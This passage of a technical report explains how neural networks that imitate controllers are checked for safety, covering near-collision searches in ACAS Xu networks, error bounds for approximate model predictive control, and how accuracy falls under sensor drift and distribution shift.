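The final networks had 1.4% fewer near collisions than the table but 16% more reversals. If each encounter counts equally, the networks had 1,451 near collisions and the table had 1,472, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

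The overall agreement rate also doesn't show where the networks and the table differ. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026) compares the ACAS Xu tables with five of the 45 networks commonly used in research. The networks agreed with the tables in 92–99% of states where the advisory is clear of conflict, but in only 57–70% of states where it is a turn. Some of this mismatch may come from the tables, which have a different grid from the one Julian and colleagues describe and may be another version. Even so, the results suggest that the networks are least accurate where the aircraft needs to turn.

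### Searching backwards from a collision

Small differences between the network and the table have many chances to matter in a closed loop. If each of the network's advisories independently had a 2% chance of differing from the table's, a series of 60 would contain at least one difference 70% of the time. Real errors are not independent, and a later advisory can often correct an earlier one, so this calculation does not give the risk of a collision. To find that risk, researchers have to follow the aircraft through the whole encounter.

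Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, tried to prove that no encounter ends in a near collision, meaning that the aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally with no vertical separation. They favoured the system by assuming that the sensors are perfect, the ownship follows every advisory at once, both aircraft keep a constant speed, and the intruder flies in a straight line. A system that is safe in practice should at least be safe under these conditions. Each encounter begins with the aircraft more than 60,760 feet (18.5 km) apart, which is beyond the networks' operating range. The networks have 50 units per layer, whereas those in the simulations above have 45.

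The method depends on rounding the state before the network receives it. In the first attempt, Bak and Tran rounded positions to steps of 500 feet, speeds to steps of 100 feet a second and headings to steps of 1.5 degrees. For example, if an intruder is 10,130 or 10,420 feet ahead, the network receives its position as 10,250 feet ahead. This leaves a finite number of possible inputs, so a computer can run the network on each one it needs instead of analysing the network's layers.

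Bak and Tran worked backwards from the collisions, because a forward search would have to follow a huge number of starting positions, most of which never lead to one. They divided all near-collision states into 1,267,200 groups, each with its own last advisory and ranges of position, speed and heading. Since the advisory fixes the turn rate, the computer can calculate exactly where the aircraft must have been one second earlier. It then runs the networks on rounded versions of those earlier states and keeps only the states in which the networks would have given that advisory. It repeats this step until no earlier states remain, which means that the group is unreachable, or until the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart, which means that it has found a complete path from a permitted start to a near collision.

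Such a path might exist only because of the rounding. Bak and Tran therefore took a starting point from it and simulated the encounter with the original networks and exact inputs. If the aircraft stayed apart, they halved one of the rounding steps and searched again. They usually found a near collision in the unrounded system in less than a minute on a server with 128 virtual processors.

### How the encounters go wrong

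In one of these encounters, the ownship flies at 140 feet a second (83 knots) and the intruder at 1,113 (660 knots). The networks advise right turns from the moment the intruder comes within range, but less than a minute later the aircraft are 309 feet apart. The ownship is so slow that even an immediate turn does not move it far enough.

In another case, the networks cause the near collision. The intruder approaches from behind at 1,100 feet a second, while the ownship flies at 114 and is already moving clear of the intruder's path. If both aircraft flew straight from the starting positions and at the speeds that Bak and Tran list, they would come no closer than about 4,300 feet. But the networks advise repeated right turns until the ownship has turned almost 90 degrees and is back in the intruder's path, and the distance between the aircraft falls to 254 feet.

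A third encounter lasts 159 seconds, with the intruder flying at 390 feet a second and the ownship at 111. Near the end, the advisory switches from a weak left turn to a strong right turn as the intruder passes directly behind the ownship. The network receives the intruder's direction as an angle between −180 and 180 degrees. Both of these values mean "directly behind", so when the intruder crosses this line, the input jumps from one end of its range to the other, although the physical situation hardly changes. The network's structure does not force its outputs to match at the two ends. Bak and Tran consider this jump the likely cause of the near collision.

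In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) suspect that the same jump causes errors in similar networks. They propose replacing each angle with its sine and cosine, but leave testing this to future work. At 179.9 and −179.9 degrees, the cosines are equal and the sines differ by only 0.0035, so the input no longer jumps.

### What random simulation misses

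Bak and Tran also checked whether random simulation would have found these failures. They drew the starting directions, headings and speeds evenly from the whole operating range and ran batches of 1.5 million encounters, the number Julian and colleagues used in their first test. They ran 100 batches with both aircraft at the same altitude and 100 in which the aircraft were losing vertical separation.

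At the same altitude, each batch had 17 near collisions on average, or one in 88,000 encounters. With changing altitude, the average was 0.07 per batch, or about seven in all 150 million encounters. At that rate, about 93% of batches would have no near collisions, so a tester who ran only one batch would probably have missed the problem.

The simulations also gave a misleading picture of which speeds were dangerous, as the table shows.

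| Near collisions found | 150 million random encounters | Backward search |
|---|---|---|
| Slowest intruder, same altitude | 928 ft/s | 390 ft/s |
| Fastest ownship, same altitude | 452 ft/s | 882 ft/s |
| Fastest ownship, changing altitude | 343 ft/s | 964 ft/s |

Engineers who had only the simulations might have concluded that near collisions happen only when a slow ownship meets a very fast intruder. Random testing can easily miss a failure that requires an exact combination of speeds, angles and timing, because few if any of the sampled encounters will have that combination. A backward search starts from the failure and finds the combinations that lead to it.

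These rates do not measure the risk in real airspace, where some speeds and angles are more common than others. Julian and colleagues estimated how often near collisions happen overall by drawing encounters from a more realistic model, with sensor noise and manoeuvring aircraft. The failures above can occur even when the overall rate is low. Bak and Tran point out that a system can reduce the total number of near collisions and still cause new ones.

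### Where safety has been proved

After the full proof failed, Bak and Tran restricted the ownship to speeds between 1,000 and 1,200 feet a second and rounded positions to 250 feet and speeds to 50 feet a second. The search covered 3.7 million cases in about 32 minutes and found no path to a near collision. This proves the system is safe if it rounds its inputs the same way before running the networks. The proof does not cover the original networks, because an exact input may produce a different advisory from its rounded version.

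The analysis also checks the aircraft's positions only once a second. Two aircraft approaching each other at 2,000 feet a second can cross the 1,000-foot-wide danger zone between checks. Bak and Tran say the analysis could be extended to continuous time.

The permitted speeds start at about 590 knots, faster than an airliner normally cruises, so the proof is of little practical use for drones. Just below this range, at 964 feet a second, the search found a near collision in the original system. The aircraft were 498.5 feet apart when they lost vertical separation, only 1.5 feet inside the limit. The method also took about a minute to prove the rounded system safe at fixed speeds of 200 feet a second for the ownship and 185 for the intruder.

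In an earlier analysis, *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020), Clavière, Asselin and colleagues worked forwards and in continuous time, so there were no gaps between checks. They fixed the ownship's speed at 700 feet a second and the intruder's at 600, with both aircraft at the same altitude and the intruder first detected when it was 8,000 feet away. They divided the possible starting states into 198,764 cells and calculated an outer bound on the positions the aircraft could reach from each cell. After about 12 days of computation, they had proved 90.3% of the starting states safe. The remaining 9.7% may also be safe, because an outer bound can include collisions that could never happen.

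### Is the table or the network at fault?

If the table itself leads an aircraft into a collision, a perfect imitation will do the same. Researchers could test this by running the table from the same starting positions and speeds that led to each network's failure. If the aircraft still came too close, the fault would have come from the table; otherwise, the network would have introduced it. Neither Bak and Tran nor the later studies described here report such a test, so the origin of each failure remains uncertain.

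The near collision after an immediate turn probably comes from the system's design. The designers built the table for a set range and five advisories, and the networks reproduce only those. Bak and Tran suggest extending the range beyond 60,760 feet or adding a "do not turn" advisory, since the "clear of conflict" advisory leaves the aircraft free to manoeuvre.

The jump at 180 degrees is more likely to be a fault of the network, because the network has to learn that the scores at both ends of the range match, while a table can store the same scores at both. But only a replay with the table would show whether the table's advisory also switches there.

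The turn back into the intruder's path could come from the table or from the network's errors in imitating it. Dynamic programming minimizes the expected cost over many possible futures, so the table may contain advisories that are good on average but bad in a particular encounter.

There is some evidence of faults in the table, although only for single decisions. Boniol and colleagues tested it against ten rules that researchers had written for the networks, and it broke four of them for at least one previous advisory. Under one rule, clear of conflict should not have the worst of the five scores when the intruder is distant and much slower than the ownship. *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (2023) reports that 34 of the 45 networks break this rule. Boniol and colleagues found that the table breaks their version of it for three of the five previous advisories. The two tests are not identical,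 because Boniol and colleagues used a compressed table that contains only the chosen advisories and not the scores. Even so, the networks should not be blamed for every broken rule.

These results apply to networks that imitate an early prototype of ACAS Xu, so they do not show that a current version would fail in the same encounters.

### Later checks and exact copies

Much of the research on these networks still concerns single decisions. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) includes 186 test problems about the 45 networks, and each problem covers one evaluation of a network rather than a whole encounter.

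*Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) extends the guarantee to encounters of unlimited length. The method first determines which actions leave the aircraft still able to avoid a collision. It then checks whether the network ever advises any other action, so it does not have to follow the aircraft second by second. The paper applies this method to ACAS X networks for aircraft in level flight and counts the regions in which the networks give unsafe advisories.

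Christensen and colleagues tried to remove the differences between network and table. They trained 40 small networks on a simplified horizontal system in which both aircraft always fly at 200 feet a second. They then ran each network on all 53,792 of its grid points and, wherever it was wrong, stored the correct advisory as an exception. At run time, the device rounds the state to the nearest grid point and uses the stored advisory if there is one. Otherwise, it runs the network. The networks were right at 99.65% of the points on average, and together with the exceptions they take up 4.76 MiB.

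This guarantees the table's advisory at every grid point, but between grid points the device can only use the advisory for the nearest grid point. The sizes also do not apply to the full ACAS Xu, because Christensen and colleagues estimate that it would have about 1.2 billion states for each network, more than 20,000 times as many.

Instead of using a network, Boniol and colleagues convert each table into a binary decision diagram, a graph that tests the rounded state one bit at a time and merges branches that lead to the same results. Many branches merge because neighbouring states often have the same advisory. The conversion shrank each of the five tables from 944 MB to between 1.8 and 2.8 MB without changing any advisory. Together, the diagrams take up about 12 MB, a tenth of the limit that Julian and colleagues had set for older avionics. However, the diagrams omit the scores, so they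 cannot be used to combine scores for several intruders.

On a small embedded computer, a diagram took 7.4 microseconds on average and a network took 514. This comparison needs some caution because the shortest time that Boniol and colleagues report for a network on a desktop is 9 nanoseconds, which is implausibly short for 13,000 multiplications. Neither Boniol's group nor Christensen's simulated whole encounters. Their exact copies cannot cause a collision by imitating the table wrongly at a grid point, but they would repeat any collisions that the table itself causes.

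## Can the error of an imitating controller be allowed for in advance?

The designers of ACAS Xu built their table first, and researchers found out only afterwards what could happen when the networks departed from it. With MPC, engineers can plan for the network's error before they train it. They treat the error as a disturbance, like a gust of wind, and design the original controller to keep the machine within its limits even if every command is off by up to a chosen amount. They then train a network to imitate this more cautious controller and check that its error stays below that amount. If it does, the controller's guarantees also hold for the network, and nobody has to analyse the network's layers. *Learning an Approximate Model Predictive Controller with Guarantees* (Hertneck, Köhler and colleagues, 2018) sets out an early version of this method, which several groups have since modified.

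### What the original controller guarantees

Robust MPC tolerates disturbances up to a known size and offers two guarantees, recursive feasibility and stability. Recursive feasibility means that if the optimization problem has a solution now, it will have one at every later step. Without it, a drone could reach a state from which no permitted sequence of commands avoids a wall. Stability means that the machine approaches its target state and stays there. The network's error never quite disappears, so engineers often settle for a weaker form of stability, in which the machine ends up within a small distance of the target.

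A network still depends on recursive feasibility, even though it never solves the optimization problem. In a state where the problem has no solution, there is no correct command to imitate, so the network's error is undefined.

### From a wrong command to a smaller permitted region

Suppose the network's command differs from the original controller's by at most e, and let L_u be the largest change in the machine's next state per unit of change in the command. One wrong command then shifts the next state by at most L_u × e.

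L_u is a Lipschitz constant, a bound on how much a function's output can change per unit of change in its input. The machine has another one, L, for the effect of its current state. If two copies of the machine start a distance d apart and receive the same command, they are at most L × d apart one step later. If every command is wrong by up to e, the machine can be L_u × e away from the plan after one step. After two steps, this deviation has grown by a factor of up to L and the next error has added another L_u × e. After n steps, the deviation is at most

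(1 + L + L² + … + L^(n−1)) × L_u × e = (L^n − 1)/(L − 1) × L_u × e.

Constraint tightening subtracts this allowance from the limits the controller uses when it plans. For example, a machine's state might be a single number that must stay between −1 and 1, with L = 1.1, L_u = 0.5 and e = 0.02.

| Steps ahead | Allowance | Range permitted in the plan |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.010 | −0.990 to 0.990 |
| 5 | 0.061 | −0.939 to 0.939 |
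| 10 | 0.159 | −0.841 to 0.841 |
| 20 | 0.573 | −0.427 to 0.427 |
| 25 | 0.983 | −0.017 to 0.017 |

At 26 steps, the allowance exceeds 1 and no plan is possible. The allowance grows this large because of L. If L were 0.9, deviations would shrink over time and the allowance would never exceed 0.1.

The tightened limits apply only to the plan, and the machine may use the full range from −1 to 1. But the controller has to reach the narrower range by the end of its plan, so it cannot handle some starting states that ordinary MPC could.

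Tightening also provides recursive feasibility, because the controller can reuse the rest of its old plan at the next step. The state that was 20 steps ahead is now 19 steps ahead, where the permitted range is wider by 0.061 on each side. The latest wrong command moved the machine by at most 0.01, and over 19 steps this deviation can grow to at most 1.1^19 × 0.01, which is also 0.061, so the old plan still fits. The old plan lacks only a final command, so the designers require every plan to end in a small region around the target where a simple feedback law can supply one.

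In *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control*, Alsmeier, Pfefferkorn and Findeisen (2026) simulate a drone that moves only up and down. They allow for thrust errors of 3 newtons in a range of 60 and plan 30 steps (1.5 seconds) ahead. Although L is only 1.05, the allowance near the end of the plan removes almost a third of the permitted altitudes and more than a third of the permitted speeds. They chose 30 steps as a compromise, because planning further ahead would reduce these ranges even more.

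The formula gives a larger allowance than necessary because it is based on every deviation growing until the end of the plan, whereas the real controller measures the state and plans again at each step. Hertneck and colleagues assume instead that some feedback law could pull the machine back towards its plan after a small deviation. The effect of each error then fades, and the allowance levels off. In their example, a controller adjusts the coolant flow to hold a simulated chemical reactor at an unstable operating point. It plans 180 steps ahead, yet their formula gives an allowance of only about 27% of the permitted range at the end of the plan, and no more than about half for a plan of any length. An earlier method based on Lipschitz constants would have required command errors below 10^−41, far smaller than the rounding errors of ordinary computer arithmetic.

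### Testing the error on random runs

The designers still have to show that the network's error stays below e. Hertneck and colleagues do this with random simulated runs, as the designers of the impact wrench controller later did. A run succeeds if the error in the coolant flow, which ranges from 0 to 2, does not exceed 0.0051 before the reactor gets close to its target. They count whole runs because the starting states are independent, but successive states within a run are not.

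Hoeffding's inequality limits how much the observed success rate can flatter the network by luck. With p runs, the chance that the true rate is more than m below the observed one is at most exp(−2pm²). For a margin m of 0.01 and 99% confidence, the designers need

p = ln(100) / (2 × 0.01²) ≈ 23,000 runs.

The number of runs needed does not depend on how many state variables the machine has or how large the network is. It grows quickly as the margin shrinks, and a margin of 0.001 takes 2.3 million runs.

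Hertneck and colleagues use a version of the inequality that also limits errors in the other direction, so it needs about 26,500 runs for the same margin. Of their 34,980 runs, 99.87% succeeded, so they could be 99% confident that the true success rate was at least 99%. The procedure took about 500 hours on a quad-core PC, including generating 1.6 million training examples. The network needed 3 milliseconds per command, compared with 710 for the solver.

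As with the wrench, the guarantee covers only starting states drawn the same way as in the test. Suppose the network fails in one corner of the permitted region that contains 1% of the possible starting states. The 99% guarantee will still be true even if the plant starts in that corner every morning and fails each time.

Hoeffding's inequality also requires more runs than necessary when nearly all of them succeed, because it allows for the much wider scatter of success rates near 50%. With the method that Karg and colleagues used for their kite controller, 461 successful runs in a row are enough for the designers to be 99% confident that at least 99% of future runs will succeed. If they want to tolerate up to ten failures, the same method requires 2,421 runs. Hoeffding's inequality would require about 23,000 runs for the same claim, even if none failed.

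The method also accounts for designers who test several controllers and pick one that passes. Ten candidates have ten chances of a lucky result, so Karg and colleagues divide the permitted 1% chance of error by ten. This raises the number of runs only from 461 to 691.

### Retraining until the network passes

In *Learning the NMPC with Stability Guarantees*, Yu, Sun and colleagues (2026) use the test in a process of trial and error. They choose the permitted error, tighten the limits, train a network and test it on random runs. If the result is too uncertain, they add runs. If the network still does not pass, they enlarge it or the training set and start again. A network that passes must pass again on new runs, because the first result may have been luck.

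The empirical Bernstein inequality can replace Hoeffding's inequality, and it takes the observed scatter of the results into account. In a simulated example of an unstable system with two state variables, the error stayed within the limit in 90.95% of 100,000 runs. At 99.999% confidence, the true rate was at least 90.47% by the Bernstein inequality and at least 90.17% by Hoeffding's. Both bounds exceeded the required 90%, but neither did with 10,000 runs.

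A 90% success rate would be poor for a safety guarantee, but the runs that exceeded the error limit were not necessarily dangerous. The stability proof required an error below 0.00026 on a command that ranges from −2 to 2. All five commands in the network's planned sequence had to meet this limit, although the device uses only the first. Yu and colleagues also tested the outcome directly by running the controller from 500,000 random starting states, and every run reached the target without breaking any of the system's limits. By the count that Karg and colleagues use, this gives 99% confidence that fewer than one starting state in 100,000 leads to a failure in the simulated system, which is a much stronger guarantee than testing the error gave.

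The strict limit had little effect on the permitted region. On a fine grid of starting states, tightening made only 95 points infeasible. But meeting the limit took 6 million training examples and a network with more than a million weights. At four bytes each, these weights need over 4 MB, several times the Crazyflie's flash memory. Yu and colleagues suggest running such networks on embedded computers with graphics processors.

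### Covering the region with training examples

Alsmeier and colleagues replace random testing with a calculation that covers every state. Suppose the machine is in a state at distance d from the nearest training example. Between these two states, the original controller's command can change by at most L_MPC × d and the network's by at most L_NN × d, where L_MPC and L_NN are the Lipschitz constants of the two control laws. If the commands differ by at most e_train at the training example, they differ at the machine's state by at most

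(L_MPC + L_NN) × d + e_train.

To keep this below e everywhere, the designers have to place the training examples so densely that no state is further than

d = (e − e_train) / (L_MPC + L_NN)

from one of them.

The main example is a simulated reactor whose state is four concentrations, each between 0.05 and 0.45 moles per litre. The controller sets the concentration of one ingredient in the feed, between 1.0 and 1.5. With e = 0.05, e_train = 0.01, L_MPC = 3.15 and L_NN = 3.5, the distance d is 0.006. Covering the region at this density took 6,417,883 training examples. At the solver's average time of 20.73 milliseconds per example, one processor core would need about 37 hours to compute them.

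The number of examples grows exponentially with the number of state variables. In four dimensions, halving d multiplies the number of examples by 16, and adding a fifth concentration with the same range would multiply it by more than 60 if the feasible share of the region stayed the same. Lookup tables grow in the same way, but here the examples stay on the designers' computer. The network has three hidden layers of 32 units and needs 9.2 kB at four bytes per parameter, while the commands in the training set alone would need 25.7 MB.

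In simulation, the network controlled the reactor from 100 new starting states for 160 steps each, with small random disturbances. It broke no limits and took 0.59 milliseconds per command on a laptop. Its largest error was 0.00086, 58 times smaller than the permitted 0.05, so the designers had given up more room than this network needed. Under the tightening formula, the allowance takes up about a quarter of each concentration's range near the end of the ten-step plan. Lowering the permitted error, e, would restore some of this room but require more closely spaced examples. Even with the training error this network achieved, reducing e to 0.02 would require about 21 times as many examples.

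The table compares the simulated examples. The permitted error is a share of the command's full range.

| System | State variables | Permitted error | Training examples | Result of the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor with coolant control | 2 | 0.26% | 1.6 million | At least 99% of runs within the limit, at 99% confidence |
| Unstable benchmark | 2 | 0.0065% | 6 million | At least 90.47% of runs, at 99.999% confidence |
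| Vertical drone | 2 | 5% | 1.2 million | All covered states, if the Lipschitz constants are right |
| Reactor with feed control | 4 | 10% | 6.4 million | All covered states, if the Lipschitz constants are right |

The condition in the last two rows matters because Alsmeier and colleagues know L_MPC only approximately. They estimate it by measuring the slope of the original control law at 10,000 points, and the law may be steeper between these points. They can calculate a safe upper bound on L_NN from the weights, and for the reactor they adjust the weights during training to keep L_NN below 3.5. The network fitted its training examples better than required, which leaves some margin, so the calculation guarantees the bound of 0.05 as long as the true L_MPC is at most 4.6, about 45% above the estimate.

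### Bounding the extra cost instead

A command can differ greatly from the optimal one and still be almost as good. Wang, Margellos and Cannon (2026), in *Stability Certification for Approximate Nonlinear Model Predictive Control*, therefore limit how much worse the network's plan may be than the best plan, as measured by the controller's objective function, without limiting the command error. This avoids constraint tightening, which they note can make a controller too cautious.

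Their argument follows the usual stability proof for MPC. Let V be the cost of the best plan from the current state. Each time the machine carries out the first command of its plan, it has paid part of the cost, so V falls. If the network's plan costs only slightly more than the best one, V still obeys

V(next) ≤ ρ × V(now) + β,

where ρ is below 1 and β is the part of the permitted extra cost that does not shrink as the machine nears its target. Over time, V settles at or below β/(1 − ρ). With ρ = 0.9 and β = 0.01, for example, it ends up no higher than 0.1, which keeps the machine close to the target. Designers can lower β by permitting more extra cost far from the target, but ρ then rises and the guaranteed approach to the target becomes slower.

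The proof requires the network's plan to stay within every limit. In a simulation of two connected water tanks, the network's plans met this requirement for only 38.56% of 6,372 starting states. Wang and colleagues therefore added a correction at run time, which raised the share to 99.92% and left about five states without a valid plan.

To find β, their program divides the region of starting states into pieces and calculates an upper limit on the extra cost in each of them. After 200 rounds, the limit was zero in much of the region but still positive near the target. The program estimates one part of this limit, the cost of the network's plans, from 165 random states in each piece, which gives 99% confidence that the limit holds for at least 95% of the states there. The stability proof needs the limit to hold for all of them, because the machine may pass through the remaining 5% or return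 to them repeatedly. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their probabilistic result does not establish stability by itself.

### Assumptions that fail on real machines

All of these examples are simulations, and most of the proofs assume that the equations describe the machine exactly. If model error can shift the state by up to w at each step, the allowance grows to

(L^n − 1)/(L − 1) × (L_u × e + w).

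In the one-variable example above, a w of 0.01 doubles the allowance at 20 steps from 0.57 to 1.15, and the permitted range disappears. Alsmeier and colleagues include such a term but set it to 0.001. On a real machine, engineers have to measure to find a trustworthy value, which may change as parts wear. A mismatch of this kind is probably why the impact wrench missed its intended hammer angle.

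Sensors add another error. Yu and colleagues assume that the controller measures the state instantly and exactly, but a real device often has to estimate it from noisy signals. In the four-variable reactor, an error of 0.01 in the measured state could change the network's command by up to 3.5 × 0.01 = 0.035. That would use up 70% of the permitted error before counting any error in the network itself.

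Some control laws also jump: a controller that avoids an obstacle may command −1 (left) on one side of a line and +1 (right) on the other. No Lipschitz constant is large enough for such a jump, and a continuous network has to pass through the values in between. With L_NN = 3.5, going from −0.95 to +0.95 takes a distance of at least 0.54, and the network's error exceeds 0.05 throughout this strip. Alsmeier and colleagues assume that the solver keeps to one consistent set of solutions and that the irregular states take up no volume, so random disturbances almost never put the machine exactly on one. These assumptions don't deal with the strip around the line.

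Their procedure would at least reveal the problem. Two training examples 0.012 apart, on opposite sides of the jump, would require commands of −1 and +1, but the network's outputs there could differ by at most 0.042. The network would miss at least one of the commands by almost 1 and fail the check on its training error. In random testing, the jump would appear only as a lower success rate, and the network could still pass if few runs came near the jump.

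Karg and colleagues conclude that for nonlinear systems in general, designers cannot find separate upper bounds for the errors in the state estimate, the model of uncertainty and the network. For the kite, they therefore tighten the limits by a single margin and choose its size by simulation. They train controllers with different margins, run them through the same random flights, which include gusts, noisy sensors and the state estimator, and keep one that meets the required success rate. The chosen margin covers all three errors together, but only for wind and sensor noise like those in the simulator.

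## What happens when the device meets conditions that were not in its training data?

A controller's guarantees hold only under conditions like those its designers assumed or sampled, and a device may encounter other conditions in use. Distribution shift is the difference between the inputs a network receives in use and those in its training data. Under distribution shift, the network still produces a command or label, which may look normal.

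### Sources of the shift

Weather and lighting change what a camera records. Sensors age, and a technician may replace one with a different model. Units from the same production line differ slightly in weight, friction or sensitivity. If the designers trained the network in a simulator, the real machine will also differ from the simulator's equations. *PEDOT:PSS for Printed Flexible Sensors* warns that people often confuse three problems that need different remedies: the drift of one device over time, the differences between supposedly identical units, and the differences between calibration and use.

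*What changes after deployment?* (Pavan, Pezzarossa et al., 2026), a survey of learning on microcontrollers, describes the data as pairs of a sensor reading x and a correct answer y. After deployment, the readings may change, and so may the relationship between x and y. Fog changes the readings, but a stop sign in fog is still a stop sign, so training on foggy images could help. If a gas sensor's output drifts upwards, the same reading can later correspond to a different gas. A fixed function gives only one output for each input, so no set of weights can be right both before and after such a change unless another input reveals it.

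Ordinary testing can easily miss these problems. Designers usually set aside part of their data for testing, but Hyatt and Lee (2019) point out in *Requirements for Developing Robust Neural Networks* that this part comes from the same distribution as the training data and has the same gaps. *AgroVisNet* (2026), for example, presents a small network that recognizes plant diseases in 99.57% of its test images. All the images came from a collection made under controlled light. When the researchers altered the test images, the network tolerated mild blur and JPEG compression but did much worse with added noise and changes in brightness.

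### New parameters for a solver and for a network

An MPC solver works from the machine's equations. If a cart becomes heavier, an engineer can change its mass in the program, and the next solve will use the new value. In a network, the effect of the old mass is spread over thousands of weights, so there is no single number to change.

In *Parameter-Adaptive Approximate MPC*, Hose, Gräfe and Trimpe (2024) trained a network to drive a cart back and forth to swing a hanging pendulum upright and balance it. They trained it for a motor that produces 1.3 newtons per volt and a cart with an effective mass of 0.51 kg. The network failed to swing up the pendulum on either of the two real machines they tried, a commercial one (0.48 newtons per volt, 0.87 kg) and their own (1.8 newtons per volt, 1.01 kg).

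A solver would have needed only new values for five parameters. Retraining the network would have required a new set of solved examples for each machine, and the original 368,000 had taken over 12,000 processor-core hours. Hose and colleagues instead trained a second network to predict how the solver's command would change with each parameter. The device calculates

command = f(x) + g(x) · (θ − θ₀),

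where x is the measured state, f is the original network, g is the second network, θ contains the real machine's five parameters and θ₀ the values assumed in training. With the right parameters and no change to the weights, this controller balanced both pendulums. With the commercial machine's parameters, it failed on the other one.

Both networks together ran in under 2 milliseconds on a microcontroller with 96 kB of RAM. The second network has eight layers and the original has five, so the correction more than doubles the computation. The correction is a linear approximation, so it becomes less accurate as the parameters move away from their assumed values. In simulation, the uncorrected network tolerated a wider range of motor strengths than the corrected one.

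The method can correct only for parameters that the designers chose in advance. Neither network accounted for the way the pendulum's bearing sticks at low speeds, so the cart kept drifting slowly along its rail. A solver using the same equations would have missed this too. Someone also has to measure new parameters before a solver can use them, but the solver can then use them immediately, without a new set of examples.

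### A straight line outside the interval

A small example shows how a network can fail outside its training range. Suppose it has to reproduce y = x² for values of x between 0 and 1. Four ReLU units give a reasonable fit:

f(x) = 0.25 max(0, x) + 0.5 max(0, x − 0.25) + 0.5 max(0, x − 0.5) + 0.5 max(0, x − 0.75).

This function matches the curve at 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, and joins these points with straight lines. Above 0.75, all four units are active, so the output follows the line 1.75x − 0.75 however large x gets. Below 0, every unit is off and the output stays at 0.

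| x | Correct value | Network | Size of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.375 | 0.015 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.825 | 0.015 |
| 1.5 | 2.25 | 1.875 | 0.375 |
| 2 | 4 | 2.75 | 1.25 |
| 3 | 9 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| −1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The largest error between 0 and 1 is about 0.016. At x = 2, the error is 80 times as large.

Trained networks behave the same way. In *Extrapolating from neural network models* (2020), a ReLU network learned this curve with a mean squared error of about 0.00005 but continued as a straight line beyond the data. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (2020) proves that, outside the training range, the output of a two-layer ReLU network quickly approaches a straight line along any direction from the origin. Deeper ReLU networks also become linear eventually, because they have a finite number of linear regions.

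Adding units improves the fit inside the interval but barely helps outside it. With 100 evenly spaced units instead of four, the largest error between 0 and 1 is 625 times smaller, but the error at x = 2 falls only from 1.25 to 1.01. More units would never bring that error below 1, because the network's line would only approach the curve's tangent at x = 1.

Other activation functions fail differently. Networks with tanh units level off at a constant value, according to *Periodic Extrapolative Generalisation in Neural Networks* (2022). This keeps a motor command from growing without limit, but the command can still be wrong. If the designers know that the answer depends on x², they can have the device calculate x² and give it to the network as an extra input. This takes one multiplication, and the network can then follow the curve however far the input is from the training data.

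A classifier can also become more confident as its input moves away from the training data. It converts a score for each class into a probability. With two classes whose scores differ by s, the usual formula gives the leading class a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−s)). A difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 10 gives 99.995%. Far from the data, a ReLU network's scores change at a constant rate as the input moves in a fixed direction, so the differences between them usually keep growing. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) cites a result by Hein and colleagues that such networks can become arbitrarily confident there.

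Suppose a technician replaces a sensor in the terrain-sensing tyre with one whose readings are ten times too large. If the network's biases are small, its scores also grow about tenfold, and a 73% probability for gravel rises to nearly 100%. The larger readings are not extra evidence of gravel, so a high probability does not reliably indicate that the input resembles the training data.

### Ageing gas sensors

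An electronic nose identifies gases from the combined response of several sensors. In *Breath-Dx*, Poddiakov, Kruzhilov and colleagues (2026) used one with 17 sensor channels to analyse the breath of 1,234 people over 13 weeks. They compared tests on randomly chosen patients with tests on patients from weeks left out of the training data. The results below are AUCs. An AUC is the chance that a model gives a random person with the condition a higher score than a random person without it, so guessing gives 0.5.

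| Condition | Random patients | Separate weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Lung cancer | 0.812 | 0.746 |
| Chronic obstructive pulmonary disease | 0.831 | 0.767 |
| Hepatitis B or C | 0.751 | 0.698 |

For lung cancer, the network lost about a fifth of its advantage over guessing. Its score of 0.746 was barely better than the 0.729 of a model that used only the patients' age and sex.

The researchers attribute the drop to sensor drift. They trained a model to estimate the day of each measurement from the raw sensor data, and its median error was only two to three days. But different groups of patients came in different weeks, which may explain part of the drop. The test also doesn't fully reproduce real use. For lung cancer, the test data came from weeks 8 to 10, but the training data included measurements from later weeks, which a deployed device would not have had.

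Designers can make a network less sensitive to some kinds of drift. If drift adds the same amount b to two of a sensor's readings, subtracting the earlier reading from the later one removes b, because (x + b) − (x′ + b) = x − x′. In *LDAC-Net*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026) built a network that takes such differences over several time intervals and rescales each window of readings. On a benchmark with strong long-term drift, it identified 70.6% of samples correctly, 8 percentage points more than the best comparison network that used differences over a single fixed interval.

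Taking differences also discards the signal's absolute level. That level may help identify the gas, so Zhang and colleagues let the network restore some of this information. Neither step can correct the readings of a broken sensor. *PEDOT:PSS for Printed Flexible Sensors* notes that if a printed sensor cracks or an electrode comes loose, a drift correction may treat the sudden change as drift and return a plausible but wrong value.

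### Unfamiliar microphones and corrupted images

In a 2025 competition, teams built small networks to recognize ten kinds of place, such as a park or a metro station, from one second of sound. *Low-Complexity Acoustic Scene Classification with Device Information in the DCASE 2025 Challenge*, by the organizers Schmid, Primus and colleagues (2025), describes the baseline network they provided, which has 61,148 parameters and takes up 122 kB. They trained it on recordings from six devices and added three more devices for the test. Device A is a high-quality recorder, B and C are consumer devices, and the organizers simulated the rest by altering A's recordings. They then fine-tuned a copy of the network for each of the six training devices.

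| Recording device | In training data | Accuracy, general network | Accuracy, fine-tuned network |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 62.8% | 64.0% |
| B | Yes | 52.9% | 55.9% |
| C | Yes | 54.2% | 59.1% |
| S1–S3, average | Yes | 49.6% | 50.0% |
| S4–S6, average | No | 46.0% | Not available |

The network was 3.6 percentage points less accurate on simulated devices that were not in its training data than on those that were. It was far less accurate on both groups than on device A, so including a device in the training data does not guarantee good results on it. Fine-tuning helped most on device C. Fine-tuning requires a separate set of weights for each kind of microphone, although each device has to store only its own set.

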